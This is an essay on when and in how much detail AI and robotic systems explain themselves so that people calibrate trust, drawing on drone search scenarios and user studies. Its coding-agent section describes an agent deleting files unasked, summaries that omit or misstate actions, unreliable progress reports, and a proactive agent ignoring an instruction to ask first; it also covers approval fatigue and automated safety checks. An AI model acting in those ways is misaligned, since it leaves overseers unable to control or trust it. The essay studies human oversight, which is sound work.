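Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the next decision that involves trust. But if a drone reported the ridge as searched while its camera was off, the coordinator has to know immediately so that she can send someone back. The cause of the error can wait until the drone next reports a slope as searched, when it is more useful to her. The software could then show that the camera failed on the ridge and that it is recording now, and she could open the video to check. Unlike a promise, the video gives her a reason to trust the drone only if the camera is working.

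### At a later review

By evening, the coordinator knows how most of the flights turned out, and nobody is waiting for her to decide. She can compare the reason the software gave for each route with the result, and review the proposals she rejected, some of which may have been good. This can improve her mental model before the next search.

A review that covers only the failures can mislead her. Suppose the drones flew 60 routes, six of them bad, and the software gave "sheltered from the wind" as a reason for four of the bad ones. That reason would look suspicious. But if the software also gave it for 36 of the 54 good routes, the reason appeared in two-thirds of both groups, so it does not help her spot a bad route. She would find this out only by reviewing the successes too. She also needs to see the information that was available at the time, because if the hiker turned up on the ridge,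 the decision to search the gully will look worse in the evening than it did at 14:10.

Designers can also explain both before and after. In *When to Explain*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) tested this with 303 people, using an AI system that was either biased or unbiased. Explaining beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explaining afterwards seemed preferable when it was not. Doing both tended to make people feel that their trust was better calibrated, whether or not the AI was biased, although there were concerns about repetition.

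The first result may occur because a warning about bias helps people interpret errors as they see them. If the coordinator knows that the drones' image software tends to miss people in dark clothing, she will look again at a shaded slope that it reports as empty. If she learns this only afterwards, she may already have moved the crew on. With unbiased software, an early explanation gives her less to watch for, and she may prefer to get it once she has a result to apply it to.

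However, Chen, Liao and Sundar measured how well calibrated people thought their trust was, and people can be wrong about this. A coordinator who overestimates the drones may feel sure her trust is about right, and two explanations might make her surer without making her estimate more accurate.

Designers would also find it hard to choose the timing from these results, because they would have to know in advance whether the system is biased. Often nobody knows until people have used it for a while. Giving both explanations avoids the choice, and the second can be short if it only adds what has changed since the briefing.

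## How much detail to give

A well-timed explanation can still be too short to check or too long to read. At 14:09, when the drone announces that it will leave the ridge in a minute, the coordinator has time to read a few sentences but not a page. Setting the level of detail involves at least four choices, which a designer can make separately.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
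| How many causes to name | The wind | The wind, the last phone signal, the battery and the daylight |
| How abstractly to state them | "Conditions in the gully are getting worse" | "Wind in the gully will reach 45 km/h at 14:45" |
| What stretch of the task to cover | The drone's next turn | The plan until dusk |
| Whether to explain one decision or the general policy | Why this drone is leaving the ridge | How the software ranks search areas for every drone |

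The software could explain the same move in one line, briefly or in full:

- One line: "Leaving the ridge for the east gully because of wind."
- Brief: "Leaving the ridge for the east gully. Wind there will reach 45 km/h at 14:45, and this drone's limit is 40. The ridge stays flyable until dusk."
- Full: all of the brief version, plus "The last phone signal came from just below the gully. Chance that the hiker is in the gully: 30%. On the rest of the ridge: 12%. Arrival at 14:20, then 20 minutes to search. The wind forecast comes from a station 4 km away and could be 15 minutes out. Drone 2 is closer but has no thermal camera."

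The one-line version gives the coordinator almost nothing to check. With the brief version, she can look up the forecast and the drone's limit. Only the full version shows that the wind could become too strong as early as 14:30, when the drone will have searched half the gully. But she has just one minute to find that among everything else on the screen.

The brief version is more specific about the wind than the one-line version, and the full version also names more causes. If an experiment compared only the one-line and full versions, nobody could tell which change caused any difference in the results. Many studies of "more" and "less" detail have this problem.

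### Completeness and soundness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, questioned why designers of consumer software often keep explanations as simple as possible. They separated two properties of an explanation. Completeness is how much of the system it describes, and soundness is how truthfully it describes the parts it covers. "Because of wind" is sound but incomplete if the phone signal also affected the decision. "The drones never fly in winds above 40 km/h" is unsound if the software sometimes flies them in stronger winds to follow up a promising lead.

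Their 17 participants listened to songs a program had chosen for them, and after each song told a researcher why they thought the program had picked it. The program found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees (sequences of tests on features such as tempo and loudness) to choose the songs. The researchers varied the paper explanations that came with each song. The most complete set included an overview of the whole process, which the least complete set left out. The soundest set showed some of the trees the program had used, while the least sound replaced them with a single test, such as one for loudness.

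People who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding the program, while most people with the middling set scored near the bottom. Sound but incomplete explanations were also associated with poor understanding. The researchers had expected the fullest set to overwhelm people and the middling set to work best. People who received complete but oversimplified explanations gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. One of them couldn't see why the sheet kept mentioning loudness, and she was right to doubt it because the program used many other features.

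Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. A researcher also asked the participants for reasons after every song, and they had nothing to do but listen and read. The study therefore better supports giving the coordinator a full explanation the evening before a search than giving her one at 14:09.

### When more information lowered trust

A later study of trust, *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), suggested that a middle level of detail works best. In an online course, 103 people graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or careless graders. Everyone saw their final grade. Some also read an explanation of the adjustment, and others saw the explanation along with their peers' individual grades and the changes the software had made. Participants then answered questions about their trust in the grading,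 and Kizilcec combined their answers into a score from 0 to 6.

| Final grade | Grade only | With the procedure | With the procedure and individual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the student expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About what the student expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less than the others, except when they saw only the procedure. Kizilcec suggests that a fair procedure can help people accept a bad result, and that the individual grades either confused students or drew their attention back to the result. Among students whose grades met their expectations, the amount of information made no clear difference to trust.

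Trust may not peak at a medium amount of detail, because the fullest version also added a different kind of information, which could legitimately lower trust. A student who discovers that her graders disagreed widely has reason to trust her grade less. Similarly, the coordinator should trust the gully route a little less once she knows that the wind forecast comes from a station 4 km away. Kizilcec did not measure how accurate each grade was, so we can't tell which students' trust was better calibrated. The groups were also small, averaging about 17 people per cell of the table.

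### Expected outcomes or underlying data

Luebbers and colleagues compared two kinds of justification in their treasure-hunting game. Each of the 91 players played two rounds of 60 turns and earned a five-cent bonus for each treasure. When the drones' recommended path changed enough to trigger the timing rule, the software gave one kind of justification for the new path, or none.

Some players saw the expected outcome of following the new path and the old one, either how many treasures they would find on average or how many moves it would take to reach one. Others saw data about the environment on a map showing how likely each place was to contain treasure. The map alternated between the old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds, and covered either the whole maze or just the two recommended spots. For the coordinator, an outcome justification might be "Searching the gully first should find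 the hiker 40 minutes sooner." A data justification would show her how the wind and the hiker's likely position had changed.

| | Expected outcome | Environmental data | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| The same, on turns that triggered the rule | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
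| The same, on turns that triggered the rule | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw expected outcomes followed more advice, found more treasure and moved faster than either of the other groups. Yet they trusted the system less than players who saw the data. The trust scores come from the 80 players with usable survey answers. Players also found the data justifications easier to interpret and more informative. This may be because a bare forecast of four treasures instead of three is easy to act on but leaves a player nothing to examine, which makes it hard to feel confident about.

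On the turns that triggered the rule, outcome justifications produced more compliance than data did, but not clearly more than no justification. Their overall advantage of 12 percentage points over no justification therefore can't come only from what players did while reading a justification. Outcome justifications may have made players more willing to follow the drones in general. Some of the gap could also be due to chance, since there were about 36 players in each of the two justification groups and 19 in the group without.

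The drones were usually right, so players who followed their advice more often found more treasure (a correlation of 0.77). Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that players would probably have done much worse with poor advice, because the outcome justifications left them little room to question it. The experiment did not test this, and its results can't show whether either kind of justification would have helped people catch a bad recommendation.

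When most proposed routes are good, an operator who can tell good routes from bad may still make fewer right decisions than one who can't. Suppose 96 of 100 routes are good. One operator sees expected outcomes and accepts 83 percent of the routes, whether they are good or bad, so he is right about 80 times. Another sees the data and accepts 75 percent of the good routes but only 35 percent of the bad ones, a difference of 40 points. She accepts 73 percent overall and is right about 75 times. If only 60 of the routes were good, she would be right 71 times and he would be right 57 times. The players who saw data may have been telling good routes from bad in this way, or they may have been harder to persuade.

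Luebbers and colleagues recommend giving outcome justifications when the robot is much more competent than the person or time is short, and giving data when the person has expertise that the robot lacks. They designed an augmented-reality display that switches between the two according to the drone's confidence. The general advice is reasonable, but if the drone is confident and wrong, the automatic switch will show the more persuasive justification and withhold the data that might have exposed the error.

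They also found that broad justifications, covering the whole game or the whole map, tended to do better than narrow ones at what each type did best, but there was no significant difference between the broad and narrow versions of either type. They expect that narrow justifications might work better in longer, more complicated tasks.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

A system can present its uncertainty, like its reasons, in more or less detail. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or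 search the web before answering yes or no.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shaded words, the finest level of detail, raised agreement with the model by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so people followed it more without getting better at judging it. The score for the whole answer has the smallest difference in the table, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Accuracy ranged from 62 to 66 percent and did not differ significantly either.

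People who saw uncertainty scores for individual steps searched the web for about 25 percent of the questions, compared with 34 percent for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they clicked on fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. This could be dangerous, because the model produced both the answer and the scores, and language models are often overconfident.

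A more favorable interpretation is that people who saw the diagram may have been saving their searches for doubtful answers. They searched about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, a difference that was not significant in the group without uncertainty scores. If they were searching selectively, it didn't help them much, since they agreed with wrong answers as often as the group without scores did. The questions were hard enough that even careful checking could fail. One participant reported verifying the answers through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong.

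The experiment can't isolate the effect of granularity, because the groups also saw different formats (a bar, a diagram and shaded text) and scores produced by different methods. The scores for answers and steps were the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, while the shading reflected how probable each word had been when the model generated it. A word can be improbable because the sentence could have been phrased differently, even if the fact is certain. If the drones' software shaded "gully" because "ravine" had been almost as probable, the coordinator would learn nothing about the route from the shading.

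### Why this rather than that

An explanation can also be shorter because it answers a narrower question. When the coordinator asks why the drone is going to the gully, she probably wants to know why it is going there instead of finishing the ridge. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons the system did one thing rather than a particular alternative.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes how to produce a contrastive explanation for a program that plans with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. The program starts with the full list of reasons for an action and removes those that apply equally to the alternative. In the paper's example, a robot picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. But if someone asks why the robot took its own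 card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to use it.

The method shortens the longest explanations most. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

Shorter explanations did not always satisfy people. The paper's experiment used answers from 104 people who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. The full explanations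 included obvious reasons, such as the drone's goal of supporting search and rescue, and these may have made sensible actions look doubtful.

When people compared contrastive and full explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. In one case where the contrastive explanation failed, a drone with a low battery flew toward a charging station after agreeing to guide a rescuer. Its contrastive explanation was that it had moved instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. This is true, but most people would want to know why it wasn't guiding the rescuer. Only the full explanation included that reason, the drone's low battery.

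A contrastive explanation therefore depends on choosing the right alternative. Luebbers and colleagues assumed in their justifications, as in their timing rule, that the player still had the last recommendation in mind. The paper on contrastive explanations suggests letting people state the alternative themselves. If the coordinator asks "Why the gully instead of the ridge?", the answer is that the ridge can wait. If she asks "Why this drone instead of drone 2?", the answer is the thermal camera. Either answer is quicker to read than the full explanation, which contains both.

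The systems in the experiment behaved sensibly, but a contrastive explanation could make a bad plan harder to notice. If the coordinator asked about the ridge, the explanation would leave out the warning about the distant wind station, because that warning concerns the gully itself.

### Fixed, staged and requested detail

The software can give the one-line version first, then add the rest in stages or only when the coordinator asks, so a designer doesn't have to pick one length for everybody.

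*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested how well 32 people critiqued a tool that recommends real estate after reading about its training data. They read either a summary or a detailed account, all at once or in steps. People who read the details in steps wrote the best critiques, and their mental workload was comparable to that of people who read a summary. Reading the same details all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than reading a summary. People preferred the summaries even though these did not help them evaluate the tool.

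Only about eight people saw each version if the groups were equal, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The participants could also go at their own pace, which the coordinator can't do while a drone is turning. Staged detail seems better suited to a briefing or an evening review.

Detail on request would interrupt her less during the search. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) address this kind of work in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, where a person supervises a team of robots and software proposes what to do. They note that operators often underuse such software because they don't trust it. A skeptical operator has a motive to open an explanation, and finding good reasons there could bring her trust closer to what the software deserves.

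An operator who trusts the software too much sees no reason to examine it closely. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, 21 participants saw uncertainty scores but did not check the answers. Some said they trusted the AI, and others said its answer already looked reliable and complete. Twelve of the 21 had seen the diagram of reasoning steps, which seemed to replace outside checking. Similarly, Kizilcec argues that students who got the grade they expected had little motivation to examine the information about it closely.

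People also fail to ask when they don't realize that they have misunderstood. All of Kulesza and colleagues' participants wrongly assumed at some point that the music program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Everyone had a sheet listing exactly what the program used, but they seldom consulted it and mostly read the sheet about the current song. They also made little use of the overview of the whole process, although half of those who referred to it then described the process correctly. The researchers suggest starting with a concrete explanation of one choice and letting people open the overview from there. This would make the overview easier to find, but it wouldn't help people who are sure they don't need it.

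Busy people may not ask for full explanations either. Reading 100 of them at half a minute each would take the coordinator 50 minutes. If she opens only those for proposals that surprise her, she will miss the reasons for bad proposals that look ordinary. A timing rule based on surprise has the same problem.

The software could reduce this risk by showing some facts without being asked, since she won't know to ask how far away the weather station is if she assumes the drone measured the wind itself. It might add "forecast could be 15 minutes out" to the one-line version whenever an error of that size would change the plan, and leave the phone signal and drone 2's missing camera for her to open. If it chose these facts by their effect on the decision rather than by how surprised she is likely to be, it would also show them for proposals that look ordinary.

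## Timing and detail together in long-running AI agents

A designer can set the timing and detail of a single explanation separately, but when an agent takes hundreds of actions, each choice limits the other. Suppose that, after the search, a developer asks a coding agent to change the drones' planning software so that it uses wind readings from the drones as well as the weather station's forecast. The agent takes about 200 actions, which include reading files, editing code, running tests and deleting old data. At half a minute each, reading a full explanation of every action would take the developer an hour and 40 minutes.

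Timing also limits which details the agent can give. Before it starts, the agent can describe its approach but not its 150th action, which depends on what it finds in the files and tests before then. The developer can see the exact command only immediately before it runs or afterwards. That leaves four basic arrangements.

| What he sees | Timing and detail | What he can catch | What he may miss |
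|---|---|---|---|
| A request to approve each action | Early and fine | A harmful command, before it runs | A bad approach made up of reasonable-looking steps |
| A plan to approve | Early and coarse | A misunderstanding of the task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| A full log | Late and fine | Any recorded mistake, and where it began | The chance to prevent it, or one bad line among thousands |
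| A summary | Late and coarse | A result that isn't what he asked for | Whatever the agent left out or didn't detect |

Suppose the agent misunderstands the task and replaces the station's forecast instead of adding to it. The developer could spot this in one line of the plan. If he approved actions one at a time, he would see dozens of edits that each look sensible. Now suppose the agent deletes a folder of flight records halfway through to make room for its tests. The deletion would not be in the plan, but the developer would see it in a permission request before it happened. He could learn from the log how it happened, but the records might already be gone. The summary "Wind readings added, all tests pass" could be true and still leave out the deletion. It could also give the wrong reasons for what the agent did, as other explanations from language models can.

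Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, similarly distinguish explanations that help a user prevent an agent's mistakes from those that help correct them afterwards. For example, once an agent has mistakenly sold a product at half price, the seller can only try to limit the damage.

### An invented comparison

In an invented example, an agent asks a developer for permission 200 times. He spends 5 seconds on each request, or about 17 minutes, and catches 20 percent of the agent's errors. If he instead reviews a ten-step plan at 20 seconds a step, he spends a little over 3 minutes. The plan shows 60 percent of the errors, and he catches half of those, or 30 percent of all errors.

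On these figures, he catches more errors by reviewing the plan, and does it in a fifth of the time. He could use the time saved to look at the 40 riskiest actions for 20 seconds each. But the advantage depends on how well he reads the plan. If he caught only a quarter of the errors it shows, he would catch 15 percent of all errors, fewer than with the permission requests. The comparison also counts all errors equally, although a deleted folder may matter more than several clumsy edits.

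Nobody appears to have measured what share of a coding agent's errors is visible in its plan, or what share of those a developer catches at work. The 20 percent figure for single actions is also a guess, because the nearest experiment tested only obviously dangerous commands. A company could get the number of requests and the seconds spent on each from its logs, but to get the error rates, someone would have to determine which actions were wrong.

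### Approving single actions

Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of single actions but rejected 39 percent of plans. More of the plans may have needed changes, and users may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of something to add, so these rates don't show that users catch more errors in plans.

When reviewing single actions, testers blocked only 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has not published an equivalent experiment with flawed plans.

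As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed. Experienced users were more likely than new ones to let the agent act without asking. People who did so could still choose early, detailed supervision in the settings, but they mostly did not use it.

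The automated check that now replaces most of these requests blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their reviews would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 percent.

Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, and of those with the check, 2.4 percent did. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. Anthropic also sells the product it was evaluating.

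The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would probably stop the agent from deleting the flight records, but it could miss a harmless-looking edit that removes the station's forecast. Software can therefore do much of the early, detailed safety review, but the developer still has to judge whether the agent is doing the right job. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

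### Approving plans

The best experimental evidence on plan review is less encouraging than the 39 percent rejection rate. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each step, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

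Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among those who saw the plans but could not edit them, average trust was 87 percent for both the correct plans and the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans did not bring their trust closer in line with whether the plans were correct.

The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. One of the flawed plans still led to the right result 78 percent of the time when the agent ran it automatically, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The currency errand is a fairer test. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the errand failed every time unless somebody edited the plan. At least 80 percent of the people who could not edit the plan still trusted it.

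People who supervise a plan can add errors as well as remove them. Editing raised the success rate on the currency errand from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, but it also made the three correct plans worse.

In the trip-planning errand, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error people could not have found by reading the plan. Only 6 percent of trips came out right when the agent worked alone, compared with 23 percent when people could correct each step. Most participants still missed the mistake, even though it was visible to them.

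If the developer in the invented comparison caught only about 13 percent of the errors visible in a plan, as He and colleagues' participants did, he would catch 8 percent of all errors by reviewing the plan, fewer than the 20 percent assumed for single actions. But the developer may well do better, because he knows his own software and what he wants from it. The participants were checking somebody else's errands with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's coding agents. Such familiarity with the work could also explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans.

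### Checks and reports along the way

A supervisor can check an agent's work at selected points during a task instead of approving every action or waiting until the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for choosing these points, based on how likely each step is to be right and how long people need to confirm the work, find an error and redo the steps after it.

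In one experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checks at the points the model selected reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, compared with a single check at the end. The reduction was about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but the extra checks increased the time by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

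The amount of work the agent must redo explains this pattern. Suppose a task has 12 steps of 10 seconds each. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent redoes three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 11, earlier checks find nothing and only add time.

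Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. They wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as shopping, but the shopping agent was the most likely to go wrong at any given step. If users had set the timing by how hard each task seemed, the shopping agent would have had too few checks.

These results are better evidence about time than about vigilance, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which gave people good reason to look for one. A developer whose agent is nearly always right would probably look less carefully. The experiment also did not test different levels of detail, although people with more checks had fewer steps to review at each check.

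Early involvement also appears to help with research agents, which gather sources and write a report. In *IDRBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, feedback at a single stage helped most during planning for both of the AI models compared. Feedback at every stage gave the best overall results. However, the amount of feedback allowed differed between stages, so planning may have had an advantage unrelated to its timing.

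Intermediate checks depend on knowing how far the agent has got, which agents do not always report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which agents had to end messages with a tag showing whether they were waiting for the user or had finished. They gave valid intermediate reports in only 263 of 440 runs (59.8 percent), and most of the failures were missing tags. The researchers treat this only as a reason for further study, since the test could not separate the effect of the task's stage from other causes, such as the wording of the instructions. Still, a designer would be safer measuring progress from the log of completed actions than from the agent's own reports. Even an accurate report that step 6 of 10 is complete would not show whether step 6 was done correctly.

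An agent can also pause to ask a question. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with coding agents on software problems. The researchers note that more clarifying questions can improve the interaction but also make it feel like more effort. A question such as "Should I keep the station's forecast?" is worth that effort because the answer changes all the work that follows.

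### Agents that act without a request

Some agents start work that nobody asked for. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examined how people judge such agents, using written scenarios with 30 participants familiar with AI. In one scenario, a user tells an agent always to get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent asks first. On day 4, it adds a suitable session without asking, then reports exactly what it added and when.

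Across the scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about how much it should do on its own, even though its work was still correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the agent respected those wishes again. In the calendar scenario, a detailed report afterwards did not make up for failing to ask a short question first. Some loss of trust was probably appropriate, because an agent that ignores a standing instruction once may do so again when the result matters more.

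In simulations, AI models often fail to match the user's preference about whether they should prepare work, suggest it or carry it out. Oh and colleagues tested nine models, and even the best matched that preference in only 52 percent of cases.

Participants also cared about when the agent did the work. Only 26.7 percent accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing, but 97.8 percent accepted help prepared during inactive hours, even if it needed correcting the next morning. Participants were reacting to stories, so these figures may overstate how patient people would be with real corrections.

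If people prefer to have agents work overnight, nobody will be awake to approve each action. The developer could approve a plan in the evening, read a summary in the morning, and check the log if anything looks odd. While he sleeps, he would have to depend on automated checks and limits he set beforehand, such as a rule that the agent may not delete flight records.

### What no study has compared

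Researchers have identified timing and detail as open questions, but mostly as separate ones. In 2022, the National Academies called for research on which information a system should show, when to show it, and how the timing of an explanation affects trust. They came closest to combining timing and detail when they asked which aspects of transparency should be provided in real time, during planning or in a later review. They also asked whether different types of information should appear continuously, in sequence or on demand, but not whether the best level of detail changes with the timing.

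A few experiments have varied timing together with another factor. In 2023, Musick, Hauptman and colleagues varied both the content and the timing of explanations in an experiment with 150 people. The software they studied shares information about the members of temporary teams, who must first agree to disclose it. Explaining the benefits increased disclosure when people were deciding what to disclose, and increased trust in the software when it was making recommendations.

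The result suggests that the same kind of content can have different effects depending on when it is given. But "content" in that study meant the subject of the explanation, not its level of detail. The study measured disclosure and trust, which do not show whether people could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Chen, Liao and Sundar varied both timing and whether the AI was biased, and measured how well calibrated people felt their trust was. He and colleagues compared involving people in plans with involving them in single steps, but a plan is both earlier and coarser than a step, so their experiment can't separate the effects of timing and detail. The studies of detail described earlier compared explanations without varying when people received them.

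No published experiment appears to have varied the timing and detail of an agent's explanations independently, given everyone the same facts, and measured whether people stopped wrong actions and allowed right ones. Invented results, given as discrimination in percentage points, show why this matters.

| | Explained before | Explained after |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 20 | 35 |
| Ten actions at a time | 40 | 25 |

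A researcher who explained one action at a time would conclude that later explanations are better by 15 points, while one who explained ten at a time would conclude that earlier explanations are better by the same amount. Averaging over both levels of detail would make timing seem to have no effect. Experiments that vary only one property could keep producing contradictory results like these.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

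A scripted agent could carry out 80 actions per session, eight of them wrong. Because researchers would know every action in advance, they could show the same information before or after it. They would prepare one relevant fact about each action and randomly assign people to four groups. One group would see each fact just before the action, and another would see it just after. The other two would see the facts in batches of ten, one group before each block of ten actions and the other after it. All four groups would receive the same 80 facts by the end.

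This design varies how finely the information is divided but still shows all of it, whereas a real plan or summary leaves some out. Two more groups could therefore receive a one-sentence summary of each block, one group before the block and the other after it. Comparing them with the groups that saw full batches would show what people lose when the details are missing.

Some of the wrong actions should look wrong by themselves, such as deleting the flight records, and others only to someone who remembers the purpose of the task, such as removing the station's forecast. If the four-way comparison above is right, people should catch more of the first kind when they see one action at a time, and more of the second when they see a whole block of actions.

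The main outcome would be discrimination, with letting an action stand counted as following the agent. Undoing an action should take participants as long as stopping one, or the groups with late explanations might leave errors alone to avoid the extra work. Researchers could separately calculate how much harm it would do to discover an error late when the action can't be undone.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers would pause the task at random moments, hide the screen, and ask participants what the agent had just done, why, and what it would do next. They should also record reading time, because the same amount of information can take different amounts of effort to read.

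Each person should attend at least four sessions, spread over several weeks. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant even within a session, so an arrangement that works best in the first hour might not work best in the fourth week. Four sessions would also give each person 32 wrong actions to catch, enough to show whether they were getting better at telling wrong actions from right ones or only approving faster.

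## Adjusting explanations to a person's estimated trust

A designer who fixes the timing and detail of explanations in advance has to choose for everybody. But one coordinator may be accepting every route by mid-afternoon while another rejects most of them, and the same display is unlikely to suit both. Some researchers have therefore built or proposed software that estimates how much a person trusts it and changes the display to match. (The timing rule in the treasure-hunting game also adapted to the player, but to what the player expected, not to trust.)

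Such software works in a loop. Suppose a storm darkens the hills while the drones' image software is searching the slopes for the hiker. The coordinator can either accept the software's result or look through the pictures herself.

1. The software observes that she has let it check the last three slopes.
2. It estimates that she trusts it more than her own eyes.
3. It compares this with its reliability, which has fallen to 50 percent in the storm, while she would be right 85 percent of the time.
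4. It changes the display by adding a warning beside the button that hands over a slope.
5. It observes her next choice, and removes the warning if she checks the slope herself.

The second and third steps are the hardest, because the software has to infer her trust and may be wrong about its own reliability.

### Warnings triggered by choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, estimate a person's trust from her choices alone. If she hands a task to the system, they assume she expects it to do better than she would. They call this over-trust if she would do better herself. The software therefore needs only her choice, her success rate and its own.

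This method detects unwise choices rather than wrong estimates of the software's accuracy. Suppose the image software is right 90 percent of the time, the coordinator believes it is right 99 percent of the time, and she would be right 75 percent of the time on her own. She overestimates the software, but handing the slope over to it is still her best choice, so the method gives no warning.

In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time at first, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50 percent. The researchers had told participants to expect about 75 percent accuracy from their own inspections, but in the storm participants got between 85 and 90 percent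 right. Throughout the experiment, a gauge on every participant's screen showed the current reliability of the automatic inspection.

Four of the five groups also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Right after the participant pressed the button, they got a red warning triangle, a tone that fell in pitch, a written message ("This choice might not be a good idea"), or a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state. The storm figures below cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

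| Cue | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, storm | All inspections correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gauge only) | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Every group with a cue inspected significantly more checkpoints manually once the storm came, while the group with only the gauge did not. But during the storm, only the group that saw the written message inspected significantly more checkpoints manually than the gauge-only group. Working with the drone, people who saw the message were also significantly better at telling damaged road from intact road. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

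The accuracy figures are close to what the change in choices would produce. If manual inspections are right 88 percent of the time and automatic ones 50 percent, someone who does 22 percent of inspections manually will be right about 58 percent of the time, and someone who does 63 percent manually will be right about 74 percent of the time.

A constant display can therefore fail even when the number it shows is correct. People may not have looked at the gauge, or may not have connected it with their choice. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because it was the only cue to mention the choice. It also left people with one obvious alternative, unlike the general reminder to be careful that failed in the unmanned-vehicle experiment.

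The experiment doesn't show that the cue has to depend on the person's behavior. The software could have shown everybody the same message when the storm began, but no group tested this. Manual inspection was also the better choice throughout the storm, so people who just obeyed the message would have done as well as people who reconsidered their trust. Of the 194 people who took part, the researchers analyzed the 116 who completed at least 15 inspections in time, with 18 to 29 in each group. They did not test cues for people who trust a system too little.

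People also hand over tasks for reasons other than trust. Participants had a time limit, and automatic inspection was faster. The coordinator may let the software check a slope because she is on the radio to the ground crew. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's success rate by a number for her willingness to do the task herself. If she would be right 75 percent of the time but the radio call lowers her willingness to 0.6, the software uses 45 percent, which is below its own success rate of 50 percent, so it gives no warning. Someone would still have to find the right number for each situation.

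### Planning with hidden trust and workload

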